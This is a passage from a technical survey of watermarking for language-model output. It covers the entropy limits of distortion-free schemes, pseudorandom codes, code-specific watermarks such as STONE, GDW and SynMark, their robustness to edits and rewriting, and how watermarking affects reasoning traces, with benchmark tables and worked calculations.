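| News summaries | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Recall of facts | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
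| Understanding of concepts | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

On the last two tasks, which ask for specific facts, no scheme reached even one in a hundred.

Most of the experiments also derived the keyed numbers from a counter, which gives every token a fresh number. This avoids a problem with hashing the preceding tokens, where the detector has to discard repeated contexts, which are common in programs. But if someone inserts a line, the counter no longer lines up with the tokens that follow. Speed is a smaller concern, though both schemes slowed Llama 2 by about 30%, compared with about 10% for Gumbel-max.

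### Why a forced text cannot carry a mark

If the model has only one possible output, no choice of scores can help. A distortion-free sampler must produce that output under every key, so a detector that flags it would also flag the same text written without a key.

The argument extends to texts that are likely but not certain. Suppose the model writes a text with probability P, and the detector flags that text under a fraction α of all keys, so α is the false-positive rate. Averaged over all keys, a distortion-free sampler also writes the text with probability P. Even if it wrote the text only under keys that trigger the detector, the probability of writing the text and having it flagged could not exceed α. The detector therefore catches at most α/P of the sampler's copies of the text.

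A detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand can reliably catch a watermarked text only if P, the probability that the model generates that text, is at most one in a thousand. Cryptographers call −log₂ P the text's empirical entropy, which must therefore be at least about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. A 57-token function with 0.05 nats per token has only 2.85 nats in total. At the same false-positive rate, even the best detector could catch a distortion-free watermark in at most about 1.7% of the copies of such a function.

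### Waiting for entropy to accumulate

Christ, Gunn and Zamir set a stricter standard in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Their watermark is undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original with any feasible computation, even after many requests. Plain Gumbel-max does not meet this standard because it gives the same answer whenever a user repeats a prompt.

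Their sampler treats text as a string of binary digits and chooses the first ones with true randomness. As it writes, it adds up −log₂ p for each digit, where p is the probability the model gave that digit. When the total is high enough, the sampler uses the passage so far as a seed and combines it with the key to produce a number for each later digit. It writes a 1 if the number is below the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise. The detector tries each possible passage as the seed and checks whether the digits after it fit the resulting numbers.

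The sampler hides the watermark by waiting until the response has accumulated enough entropy to seed it. A passage with 128 bits of empirical entropy has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, so two responses will practically never share a seed, and users can't find repeated patterns. If a response never accumulates that much entropy, the sampler doesn't watermark it.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) restates the guarantee so that a stretch of length ℓ is detectable if its empirical entropy is at least (8/ln 2)λ√ℓ bits. Here λ is the security parameter, which sets how small the chances of failure must be. It is not the probability limit in the HeavyWater analysis. The total entropy required grows with the square root of the length, as it does for the basic detectors. The constants are so large that, with λ = 128, binary text must be longer than about two million digits to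 meet the condition on average. A practical detector could accept much higher error rates and much shorter texts.

The scheme is vulnerable to editing because changing one token of the seed changes every keyed number derived from it. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that it can't withstand random changes to any fixed fraction of the tokens. Low entropy makes this worse because the seed has to be longer. At 1 nat per token, a seed with 128 bits of entropy takes about 89 tokens. If an editor replaces 1% of the tokens at random, the seed survives intact 41% of the time. At 0.137 nats per token, the minimum for the AIME traces, the seed takes about 650 tokens and survives 0.15% of the time.

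### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, showed how to make an undetectable watermark that tolerates edits. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it from a damaged copy. This redundancy normally creates a pattern, but a pseudorandom code hides it, so the codewords look random to anyone without the key.

The sampler generates a codeword and matches each token to the next bit when it can, without changing the model's probabilities. It often succeeds when several tokens are plausible, but a forced token matches its bit only by chance, half the time. The decoder can't distinguish a forced token from one that an editor has replaced, so low entropy and editing use up the same error-correcting capacity.

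The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise, or LPN. The task is to recover hidden bits from many equations, a fraction of which are wrong. Each equation gives the parity of some of the bits, meaning whether their sum is odd or even. Cryptographers believe LPN is hard, but nobody has proved it.

Early codes of this kind needed a lot of entropy. Christ and Gunn designed theirs for a model that writes single bits. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits to encode, and the straightforward conversion needs entropy in proportion to that number. Golowich and Moitra's 2024 scheme withstands deliberate insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, but it also requires a constant fraction of tokens to have entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Even the news passages in the green-list experiments had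 only about 1.6 bits of entropy per token.

### One bit in a fraction of the tokens

Mazor and colleagues removed the dependence on vocabulary size. Their sampler uses a secret function that assigns 0 or 1 to every token, and keeps the same function for a whole codeword. At each step, it draws two tokens from the model. If their bits differ, it writes the token whose bit matches the codeword. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random.

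This is a one-round tournament in which the codeword decides the winner. Unlike in an ordinary tournament, replacing a token can change only that token's bit.

The theorem requires a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch, here called δ, to have at least one bit of empirical entropy, meaning that the model gave each of them a probability of 50% or less. At such a step, the two draws are different tokens at least half the time, and different tokens have different bits half the time. So in at least a quarter of cases the sampler can choose between the two bits, and it picks the one that matches the codeword. Everywhere else it matches half the time, so the expected share of wrong bits is at most 1/2 − δ/8. A code that can correct errors in almost half its bits can still recover the codeword.

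What the watermark survives depends on the kind of editing and on what one is willing to assume:

- Random substitutions may affect any fraction of the tokens below one half, if LPN is hard enough. The attacker can choose in advance what would replace each word, such as a synonym, but chance decides which positions change.
- Random deletions may also remove any fixed fraction of the tokens below 100%. This result needs a further assumption, that wrong bits occur independently and with the same probability at every position.
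- Deliberate edits of any kind may affect only a very small fraction of the text, and tokens with one bit of entropy must make up a constant share of the whole output. The proof uses a code by Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, which relies on a newer and less tested conjecture. The tolerated fraction shrinks roughly as the fourth power of δ, so halving the share of uncertain tokens cuts it about sixteenfold.

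An example shows why no scheme can promise much more against deliberate edits. Suppose a model writes 2L words, each of which is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, so each word has one bit of entropy. An attacker who can change up to half the words can turn any output into any of at least half of all possible sequences. With ten words and up to five changes, the attacker can reach 638 of the 1,024 sequences. If the watermark survives every such attack, the detector must flag all the sequences the attacker can reach, so it will wrongly flag a random sequence of "Zero" and "One" at least half the time.

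The attacker can always make the words all "Zero" or all "One" by changing at most half of them, and anyone could have written either text.

### How the assumptions fit code and mathematics

The entropy condition is realistic. In the Llama 2 code completions, no token had a probability of 50% or more at 7% of steps, so δ was at least 0.07. In the AIME traces, a fifth of the tokens had more than 0.672 nats of entropy. If we treat these as even choices, δ is 0.2.

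The length condition is much harder to meet. With δ = 0.2, the sampler matches 52.5% of the codeword's bits. Even a detector that already knew the codeword and counted matches would need 6,400 tokens to detect that excess over 50% at four standard deviations. With δ = 0.07, it would need up to 52,000. A real decoder has to find the codeword first, and the theorem requires a stretch of text many codewords long, with the number set by the security parameter. A long reasoning trace might reach 6,400 tokens, but a single function will not.

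The result on deletions assumes that wrong bits are equally likely at every position. This assumption fits programs badly because a program often opens with forced tokens, such as the function header given in the prompt, and the real choices come later. The sampler makes more errors in the forced opening than in the part that follows.

Random substitution is also a poor model of how people edit code. Replacing tokens at random would break the program. A programmer who wants to remove a watermark, or just tidy up, renames variables and rewrites comments, which changes the uncertain tokens and leaves the forced ones as they were. The two-word example then applies only to the uncertain tokens. If they make up 7% of a program and each is an even choice between two options, deliberately changing 3.5% of the program's tokens can defeat any watermark of this kind.

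## Watermarks made for program code

Besides having little entropy, programs are often short and break easily. One advantage they have over prose is that software can parse them and find the places that allow a choice. The choices are mainly in names, comments, formatting and equivalent ways of writing the same operation.

### The choices in a short function

Suppose a user gives a model the first line of this Python function, which counts the even numbers in a list, and asks for the rest.

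```
def count_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

| Code | Where the model has a choice | Nearly forced |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | The name (`count` would do), and whether to write a loop at all | `= 0` |
| `for number in numbers:` | The name of the loop variable | `for`, `in numbers:` |
| `if number % 2 == 0:` | `not number % 2` is possible but rare | Almost everything |
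| `total += 1` | `total = total + 1` also works | `total`, `1` |
| `return total` | None | Everything |

The body has about 25 tokens and perhaps four real choices. If each is an even choice between two options, Gumbel-max adds an average of 2 points to a total score with a standard deviation of 5. A better detector would hardly help, because four such choices allow only 16 versions of the function, all equally likely. By the limit derived earlier for distortion-free samplers, a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand can catch at most 1.6% of the copies. A one-line comment could easily contain more choices than all of this code.

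The model can choose a name freely only when it first introduces it. It can call the loop variable `number`, `n` or `x` in the third line, but it has to repeat that name in the fourth. If a watermark's boost puts `numbers` there instead, the program crashes, so a wrong name can do as much damage as a wrong operator.

### STONE: leaving syntax unmarked

The entropy-based methods for code, SWEET and EWD, do not account for what a token does in the program. Kim, Park and Han (2025), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, argue that this is a mistake because keywords such as `for` and `return` often have the highest entropy. SWEET's entropy threshold would then tend to put the watermark on tokens that control the program's logic.

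The STONE scheme skips a fixed list of keywords, operators, delimiters, built-in types and whitespace, and applies a green list only to the remaining tokens, which are names, literal values and comments. The detector counts green tokens among these same kinds of token, so it doesn't need to run the model. Checking the HumanEval+ programs took under 5 seconds, compared with about 35 for SWEET and EWD.

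The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, versions of the two Python benchmarks with more thorough tests. "Solved" means pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves on the first attempt. The AUCs are approximate because they are calculated here from the paper's composite scores, which average correctness, detection and fluency.

| | MBPP+ solved | MBPP+ AUC | HumanEval+ solved | HumanEval+ AUC |
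|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 57.1% | – | 59.5% | – |
| Green list, plain count | 49.9% | 83% | 57.3% | 52% |
| SWEET | 50.2% | 87% | 57.4% | 71% |
| EWD | 49.9% | 97% | 57.3% | 73% |
| STONE | 57.1% | 98% | 58.7% | 78% |

STONE's clearest advantage is on MBPP+, where the model solved as many problems with it as without a watermark. On HumanEval+, the schemes differ by only about two problems solved. By the same calculation, STONE's AUC is about 73% for C++ and 72% for Java, higher than the other methods in both languages. With Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval+, EWD's watermark was slightly easier to detect than STONE's (75.5% against 74.1%), but the model solved fewer problems with it.

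An AUC in this range leaves many programs undetected. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) reran STONE on HumanEval+ with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, after correcting three errors in the released software, including one that kept the green list the same at every step. They measured an AUC of 86.9%, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector caught only 42.8% of the watermarked programs.

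### Are keywords or names more uncertain?

Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, report what looks like the opposite of Kim and colleagues' finding. They divided tokens into "syntax-critical" and "content-bearing" (names, literal values and other text). The content-bearing tokens had higher average entropy than the syntax-critical ones on every benchmark they measured.

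The choice of model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Kim and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The token classes differ much more. Kim and colleagues averaged keywords alone, while Yu and colleagues pooled them with operators, brackets, built-in types and whitespace, most of which are nearly forced. The two findings can therefore both be true of the same program. Suppose keywords make up 8% of its tokens and average 0.8 nats of entropy, other syntax tokens make up 45% and average 0.15, and content tokens make up the remaining 47% and average 0.6. Keywords then have the highest entropy of the three groups, but syntax as a whole, including keywords, averages only 0.25, less than half the average for content.

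The entropy measured for each class of token also depends on how researchers assign it. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty at a step, before it chooses a token. At the start of the example function's body, the model might write `total` to begin a loop or `return` to give the answer in one line. The entropy is the same either way, but a researcher who sorts steps by the token written would count it under names in the first case and under keywords in the second. Sorting by spelling can also count entropy from comments towards the keywords, because "for", "in", "is" and "not" are ordinary English words too.

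Kim and colleagues' counts cast doubt on whether keywords matter much to a watermark. On HumanEval+, 29% of tokens exceeded the entropy threshold of 0.9 used for SWEET. Only 12.6% of those were syntax, mostly delimiters and whitespace, and fewer than a tenth of the syntax tokens were keywords. Keywords therefore made up about 1.2% of the tokens above the threshold and 0.35% of all tokens. If one token in twenty is a keyword, only about 7% of keywords exceeded the threshold. That is hard to reconcile with keywords having the highest average entropy, unless most of them fell just below 0.9 or the average came from different text. Running one model on one set of programs and reporting each token class separately would settle the question.

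The two papers agree on which tokens hold most of the total entropy, which is what matters for a watermark. In Kim and colleagues' count, about seven eighths of the uncertain tokens were names, values and other content. Leaving syntax unmarked is therefore a sensible rule even if the argument about keywords is wrong.

The rule substitutes for measuring entropy and takes little computation. Suppose half of all tokens are syntax and only tokens above the threshold carry any signal, all equally. Ignoring syntax then removes an eighth of the signal but half of the noise variance, so the detector needs about a third less text. A detector that knew exactly which tokens were above the threshold would need about 70% less. In practice, an entropy-based detector has to estimate entropy from the text, while a fixed list ensures that the sampler and the detector classify tokens identically.

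### Using grammar to set the boost

Yu and colleagues' GDW (Grammar-Driven Watermark) also marks syntax, but more gently. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could legally come next. If the program so far ends in "return", for example, the parser has to allow for both the keyword and a longer name such as `return_value`. Only green tokens that pass this check get a boost, which is δ for syntax tokens and 2δ for content tokens.

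The detector uses EWD's formula but weights each token by its role instead of its entropy, so a content token counts twice as much as a syntax token. It needs only the key and the token lists. The parser runs during generation, where the scheme adds 14% to the time per token.

A program can pass a grammar check and still be incorrect. Both `number` and `numbers` are legal after `if` in the example function, but only one works.

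The researchers varied the strength of each watermark and plotted detection against the share of problems solved (pass@1). They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of watermarked programs caught with the share of flagged programs that had a watermark. The table gives the average F1 over a range of pass@1 that all the schemes reached, using Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Beam search keeps several partial programs at once and continues the most likely ones.

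| | HumanEval, sampling | HumanEval, beam search | MBPP+, sampling | MBPP+, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of pass@1 | 7.9–39.0% | 13.4–46.3% | 19.0–56.9% | 19.3–56.1% |
| Green list, plain count | 0.745 | 0.832 | 0.735 | 0.857 |
| SWEET | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.757 | 0.768 |
| EWD | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| CodeIP | 0.805 | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
| STONE | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
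| GDW | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.876 |

GDW came first in every setting the researchers tried, including Java and Go, but often by a small margin. With beam search, the ordinary green list came second on both of these benchmarks.

The paper describes the scores as F1 at a false-positive rate of 1%, but this may be wrong. At that rate, a detector that catches almost nothing should score close to zero, yet no scheme in any of the paper's tables scores below 0.666. A detector that flags every text scores 0.667 when half the texts are watermarked. This suggests that the software instead chose whichever threshold gave the best F1, in which case STONE's scores mean that its watermark was barely detectable.

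That would reverse Kim and colleagues' results. The sampling temperature may explain some of the difference. Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 choice into about 98/2 and so leaves very little entropy in names. The ranges in the table also include settings at which most programs fail, since every scheme, including STONE, had a strength at which the model solved at most 7.9% of HumanEval. Leaving syntax alone therefore does not protect a program from a strong boost, which is to be expected if wrong names also do harm.

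*CodeIP* (2024) trains a second network to predict the grammatical type of the next token, such as a name or an operator, and uses the prediction to steer the model towards tokens that fit. Other researchers have obtained very different results with it. Kim and colleagues found AUCs above 94%, but the model solved only 1.8% of HumanEval+ and 9.3% of MBPP+. Yu and colleagues had to rebuild part of the method because its training code was not public, and their version was among the best on HumanEval with ordinary sampling. Rankings of code watermarks may therefore depend as much on the implementation as on the method.

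### How much of the watermark is in the comments

Models often surround a program with explanations in English, and these can supply most of the evidence when a detector scores the whole response. Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CODE ACROSTIC* by scoring DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's responses to HumanEval with and without their natural language.

| | Whole response detected | Code alone detected | Problems solved |
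|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | – | 53.1% |
| Green list, plain count | 24.4% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% | 54.9% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% | 54.9% |
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% | 51.2% |

SWEET and EWD lost about four fifths of their detections. Differences in what counts as part of the program may therefore explain some of the gap between the MorphMark and SSG results on this benchmark. Comments are useful evidence, but programmers routinely edit or delete them.

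Code Acrostic, Lin and colleagues' own scheme, uses a list of cue words, which are tokens after which the next token is hard to predict. The researchers built the list by counting which tokens follow which in a large body of text. The sampler applies the green list only to tokens that come right after a cue word, and the detector scores only those tokens, again without needing the model.

This doubled the detection rate on code alone, but two thirds of the programs still went undetected. Part of the reason must be that a cue looks back only one token. Many different names can follow `def` across a large collection of programs, but in the example function the user has already supplied the name. Marking such a position adds noise and risks changing a token that has only one correct value.

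Names are also easy to change, so *MCGMark* (2024), unlike STONE, leaves names, values and comments unmarked. The sampler stops marking after words such as `for`, `if` and `def` until the next line, and skips anything inside brackets or quotation marks. In the example function, this leaves little to mark except the first words of some lines and the last two lines, where almost every token is forced. Designers must therefore choose between marking the tokens with the most entropy and marking those most likely to stay unchanged.

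### Rewriting finished code

A developer can also watermark existing code by asking a model to rewrite it and sampling the new version with a key. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* tested this on the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, which average 180 and 80 tokens respectively, including their problem descriptions. After each rewrite, software restored the original function name so the tests could still call the function.

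Every program worked before the rewrite, so pass@1 here measures the share that still worked afterward. The table gives results for Llama models with Gumbel-max, which offered the best tradeoff of the watermarks tested. Detection was measured only on rewritten programs that passed their tests, at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

| Model size | Passed, temperature 1.0 | Detected, temperature 1.0 | Passed, temperature 1.4 | Detected, temperature 1.4 |
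|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model at the higher temperature did best, but only about one function in five (0.71 × 0.29) was both working and detectable. Nearly all of the largest model's programs still worked because its token probabilities stayed highly concentrated. Even at a temperature of 1.4, the median p-value for its working programs was 0.36, which is not evidence of a watermark.

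Counting broken programs would have made the method look better. At the higher temperature, the smallest model's detection rate was 72% for all its output and 29% for the programs that worked. Failed rewrites often end in runs of repeated text, which artificially raise the score.

One of the paper's examples is a function that tests whether a number is prime. The rewrite changed the names of three variables and left the calculation unchanged, which gave a p-value of 0.003. That is suggestive, but it wouldn't pass the threshold of 0.001.

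Users of a commercial model usually have no control over its sampler. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) instead instructs the model to begin its names and comments with letters from a secret list. It then checks the result and asks for another attempt if the program fails its tests or the pattern is too weak. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on MBPP and HumanEval, the AUC was between about 90% and 98%, and around 90% of the programs worked.

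These figures are much better than those of the other schemes on short functions, and they show how freely a watermark can choose names when it doesn't have to follow the model's own probabilities. The test still needs enough names, because a name in ordinary code starts with a listed letter 52% to 62% of the time. At 55%, eight independently chosen names must all start with listed letters before the chance of a coincidence falls below 1%. The example function has only four names, and the user supplied two of them.

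### Putting a message in the code

The watermarks described so far show only whether a text is watermarked. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as the name of the model or an account number. All parts of the message have to share the same small signal. If a scheme divides its message into four blocks and assigns each token to one of them, each block gets about a quarter of the tokens and has half the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole text.

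*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) embeds eight bits in a program as four blocks of two bits. Earlier schemes used the preceding tokens to decide which block a token belongs to, so changing a name could put the tokens after it in the wrong block. SynMark trains a small network to assign a passage to the same block before and after such a change.

SynMark also limits the damage to syntax. The normal boost is 4, enough for a token to overtake one 55 times as likely. When the most likely token is a keyword, an operator or whitespace, SynMark lowers any boost that would let a token less than about a seventh as likely overtake it. The table gives the share of bits recovered correctly and the share of HumanEval problems solved. Guessing recovers half the bits.

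| | OpenCoder-1.5B | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark, solved | 40.2% | 22.0% | 34.8% |
| CodeIP, bits correct | 77.3% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| CodeIP, solved | 26.8% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| SynMark, bits correct | 80.3% | 88.5% | 87.0% |
| SynMark, solved | 37.0% | 19.7% | 27.0% |

SynMark is a clear improvement, but recovering 80% to 89% of the bits is not enough to identify anyone reliably. At these rates, the detector recovers the whole message from about a quarter of the OpenCoder programs and just under half of the CodeLlama ones, if the four blocks fail independently. The experiments also assume that the program is watermarked. The decoder always returns eight bits, even for code written by a person, and the paper reports no false-positive rate.

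Choi and colleagues avoid the entropy problem by editing finished code according to fixed rules. Their tool encodes two bits in the style of each variable name (`num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`) and one bit in each of eight kinds of equivalent construction. A model is almost certain to write `number % 2 == 0`, so a sampler has almost no alternatives to choose from, but an editing tool can change it to `0 == number % 2`, which gives the same result. Readers may notice these edits, since few programmers write comparisons backwards or mix naming styles in one file.

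The message has 24 bits, and an error-correcting code extends it to at least 32, so a file needs room for at least 32 bits. The smallest files with enough room averaged 42 lines, while a short function like the one above has only a few places to use. Longer files tolerate more changes because each extra place holds another copy of one of the bits. When the researchers altered a random tenth of the places, the detector recovered the identifier from 9.8% of the smallest files and 94.1% of the largest.

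When the marked code was left unchanged, the method recovered all 1,750 identifiers. It also raised no false alarms on 1,750 unmarked files. That test alone shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below about 0.2%, but the researchers calculate a far lower rate from the length of the message.

The evidence that the programs still work is weaker. The reported check is that every marked file could still be parsed, which doesn't show that the programs would pass tests. The most common of the eight constructions swaps the two sides of a plus sign, which is harmless for numbers but changes the result when a Python program joins two pieces of text.

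### Surviving ordinary edits

Programmers often rename variables, reformat files and reorganise functions, and these edits weaken all of the sampling-based marks. On HumanEval with beam search, GDW's trade-off score was 0.869 for unedited programs and between 0.70 and 0.84 after seven kinds of harmless edit. SynMark's bit accuracy with OpenCoder fell from 80% to 78% when names changed and to 64% when the structure changed, even though the researchers had trained it on the same kinds of edit. Changes to layout and comments don't affect Choi and colleagues' marks, because their detector reads the parsed structure of the program.

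A language model that rewrites a program can change its names and structure together. Choi and colleagues prove that a watermark made by edits that preserve a program's behavior cannot survive a rewriter whose output depends only on that behavior. Four strong models came close to being such a rewriter, leaving the identifier readable in at most 1.6% of files. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, left it readable in a third of files because it kept many of the original names and constructions.

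In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to put the watermark in whatever a rewriter tends to keep. Their system adds a message to finished code by choosing among equivalent constructions and variable names. A neural network makes these choices. The researchers train it in rounds against a language model that rewrites the marked programs and adapts its strategy each time, so the network comes to favour choices that have tended to leave a trace after rewriting.

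Across four benchmarks and five rewriting models, the average AUC after rewriting was 74.2%, and the detector read 75.3% of the message bits correctly. More than 99.7% of the marked programs still passed their tests. These results don't contradict Choi and colleagues' proof, because real rewriters work from the original text and keep some of its patterns. But the results fall far short of proving where a program came from. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier, an AUC of 74.2% corresponds to catching only about 8% of marked programs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

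## What watermarking does to a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes a trace and then an answer, and its developer can watermark both or only the answer. Watermarking only the answer leaves the model's reasoning unaffected, which matters because one changed token in the trace can lead to a wrong answer. But the trace is usually longer than the answer, and it is what a company training a rival model most wants to copy. If the trace has no watermark, that company can avoid the watermark by training on the traces alone.

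Leaving the trace unmarked also loses most of the watermark signal. Sander and colleagues watermarked both the trace and the answer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's responses to math problems, then tested each response individually. The median p-value was about one in a billion with Gumbel-max and one in a trillion with SynthID-Text. The Gumbel-max responses averaged about 2,400 tokens, so the length law implies a mean entropy of roughly 0.13 to 0.20 nats, close to the minimum calculated earlier for AIME traces. Long traces from real models are therefore about as detectable as the theory predicts.

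A developer that never shows its traces to users loses less by leaving them unmarked, because outsiders can't easily collect them.

### ReasonMark: marking only the answer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, introduced ReasonMark, which leaves the trace unmarked but uses it to adjust the watermark in the answer. The method has four steps:

1. When the trace is finished, the software scores each token in the vocabulary. To score highly, a token must have stayed probable where the model's predictions were changing most. It must also have been in close contention at some step and remained among the top candidates later.
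2. It takes the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens (the lists of numbers by which the model represents them) and finds the direction in which they vary most. This direction is meant to capture the subject of the reasoning.
3. While the model writes the answer, the software applies a green list with a different boost for each green token. The boost is 1.5 + 3s, where s is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the direction. An unrelated token gets 1.5, and one with a similarity of 0.2 gets 2.1.
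4. After each token, the software moves the direction slightly towards what the model has just written.

The detector counts green tokens in the usual way, so it needs neither the trace nor the prompt. Generation takes about 8% longer per token. The calculation in the second step does not determine which way the direction points. Unless the software corrects for this, it could give the larger boosts to the wrong tokens.

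The table compares ReasonMark with earlier schemes. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-32B and the second for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. "Unbiased" is another distortion-free scheme.

| | AIME solved (%) | AIME AUC (%) | GSM8K solved (%) | GSM8K AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 70.0 / 71.5 | – | 94.0 / 95.2 | – |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 69.2 / 70.7 | 98.16 / 98.43 | 93.0 / 94.2 | 94.1 / 94.6 |
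| SWEET | 66.0 / 67.3 | 99.86 / 99.89 | 93.7 / 94.8 | 92.5 / 93.1 |
| EWD | 69.5 / 71.0 | 99.91 / 99.94 | 93.7 / 94.8 | 95.8 / 96.4 |
| MorphMark | 68.7 / 70.2 | 88.31 / 88.79 | 93.5 / 94.6 | 76.8 / 77.2 |
| Unbiased | 65.5 / 66.8 | 85.73 / 86.26 | 92.2 / 93.2 | 80.5 / 81.0 |
| SynthID-Text | 52.3 / 53.7 | 83.12 / 83.67 | 90.5 / 91.5 | 74.2 / 74.9 |
| ReasonMark | 69.9 / 71.3 | 99.95 / 99.98 | 94.0 / 95.1 | 95.9 / 96.6 |

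ReasonMark ranks first or ties for first among the watermarks in every column, but its lead in accuracy is too small to mean much. EWD changes only the detector, so it should have the same accuracy as the ordinary green list, but the two differ by up to 0.7 points. ReasonMark's lead over EWD is smaller than that, at less than 0.4 points. SWEET marks fewer tokens than the ordinary green list and so should do no more harm, but its accuracy on AIME problems was about three points lower.

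The gap between the two models' AIME accuracies is also suspiciously steady. DeepSeek's accuracy is 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than Qwen3's without a watermark and under all 13 watermarks in the full comparison. With 1,000 answers per test, chance alone would typically move each accuracy by about 1.4 points, so the gap should vary much more. I would therefore put little weight on small differences anywhere in the table.

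 The large differences matter more, but their meaning depends on which tokens each scheme marked.

Liu and colleagues do not specify which tokens the other schemes marked or the detectors scored. But when they discuss translation, they describe conventional watermarks as covering the whole output, including the reasoning. The accuracy figures also suggest that the reasoning was watermarked. A model has normally worked out its result before it begins the answer, so a watermark confined to the answer would be unlikely to lower AIME accuracy by 18 points.

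The detectors may still have scored only the answers. In the AIME traces measured earlier, a fifth of the tokens were at least as uncertain as a 60/40 choice. A green list with δ = 2 would put a 10,000-token trace like that about 7.5 standard deviations above the unwatermarked average, for an AUC of almost 100%. By the bell-curve estimate, the reported AUC of 98.16% corresponds to only 3.0 standard deviations. That would take about 1,600 tokens, a plausible length for a detailed written solution. But repeated strings could also have lowered the AUC of a longer text by adding to the chance variation, so the detectors may have scored the traces too.

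Every scheme was easier to detect on AIME than on GSM8K, and length can explain this too. For the green list, the gap between watermarked and unwatermarked scores grows from 2.2 standard deviations on GSM8K to 3.0 on AIME. If entropy per token were the same, AIME outputs would have to be 1.8 times as long to produce that increase. The same calculation gives 2.2 times for SynthID-Text and 3.3 times for EWD. AIME solutions could easily be two or three times as long as solutions to school-level word problems. Harder problems may also leave the model less certain of each token, which would make the watermark easier to detect.

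ReasonMark's AUC on AIME is harder to explain. ReasonMark uses the same kind of detector as the ordinary green list, but its AUC implies a gap of 4.7 standard deviations instead of 3.0. That would require two and a half times as much text or a considerably stronger boost.

### How a strong green list disturbs a trace

In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) compared applying a green list to the whole output with applying it to the answer alone, with δ set to 1, 3 or 5. They tested four reasoning models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. The table gives the results for δ = 5, including the change in total output length relative to no watermark.

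| | Accuracy, no watermark | Accuracy, answer marked | Accuracy, both marked | Length, answer marked | Length, both marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 58.9% | 57.2% | −2% | +69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 82.1% | +1% | +56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.3% | 90.8% | 89.8% | +1% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.6% | 94.1% | 77.1% | +4% | +36% |

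The extra length came largely from models returning to points they had already settled. In one example, the model without a watermark wrote that a patient's calcium was normal and drew a conclusion. With a watermark at δ = 3, it wrote the same fact, then questioned it and checked it again.

This may be because words such as "wait" are among the most uncertain tokens in a trace, so boosting green tokens has a large effect on them. Suppose that, at a point where the reasoning is settled, the model has a 5% chance of writing "wait" and a 95% chance of writing another token that continues the argument. If only "wait" is green, a boost of δ = 5 raises its probability to 89%. If only the other token is green, "wait" almost disappears, and if both have the same colour, the probabilities don't change. Averaged over all the colourings, the chance of "wait" rises from 5% to 25%. With δ = 3 it rises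 to 15%, and with δ = 1 to only 6%.

The measured output lengths follow the same pattern. Watermarking the whole output lengthened it by less than 5% with δ = 1 and by 13% to 29% with δ = 3. A distortion-free scheme would keep the average chance of "wait" at 5%.

Rieff and colleagues also tested whether a watermark can change the course of an argument at a single uncertain step. They gave Qwen3-VL-32B, which reads images and text, the opening words of a response and had it continue 200 times. On one question, an opening that hinted at the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 18 points without a watermark, but a green list with δ = 3 took away 15.3 points. On another, a misleading opening reduced accuracy from 64.0% to 60.7% without a watermark and to 43.5% with a different biased scheme. The experiment used only three hand-picked questions, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how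 common the problem is.

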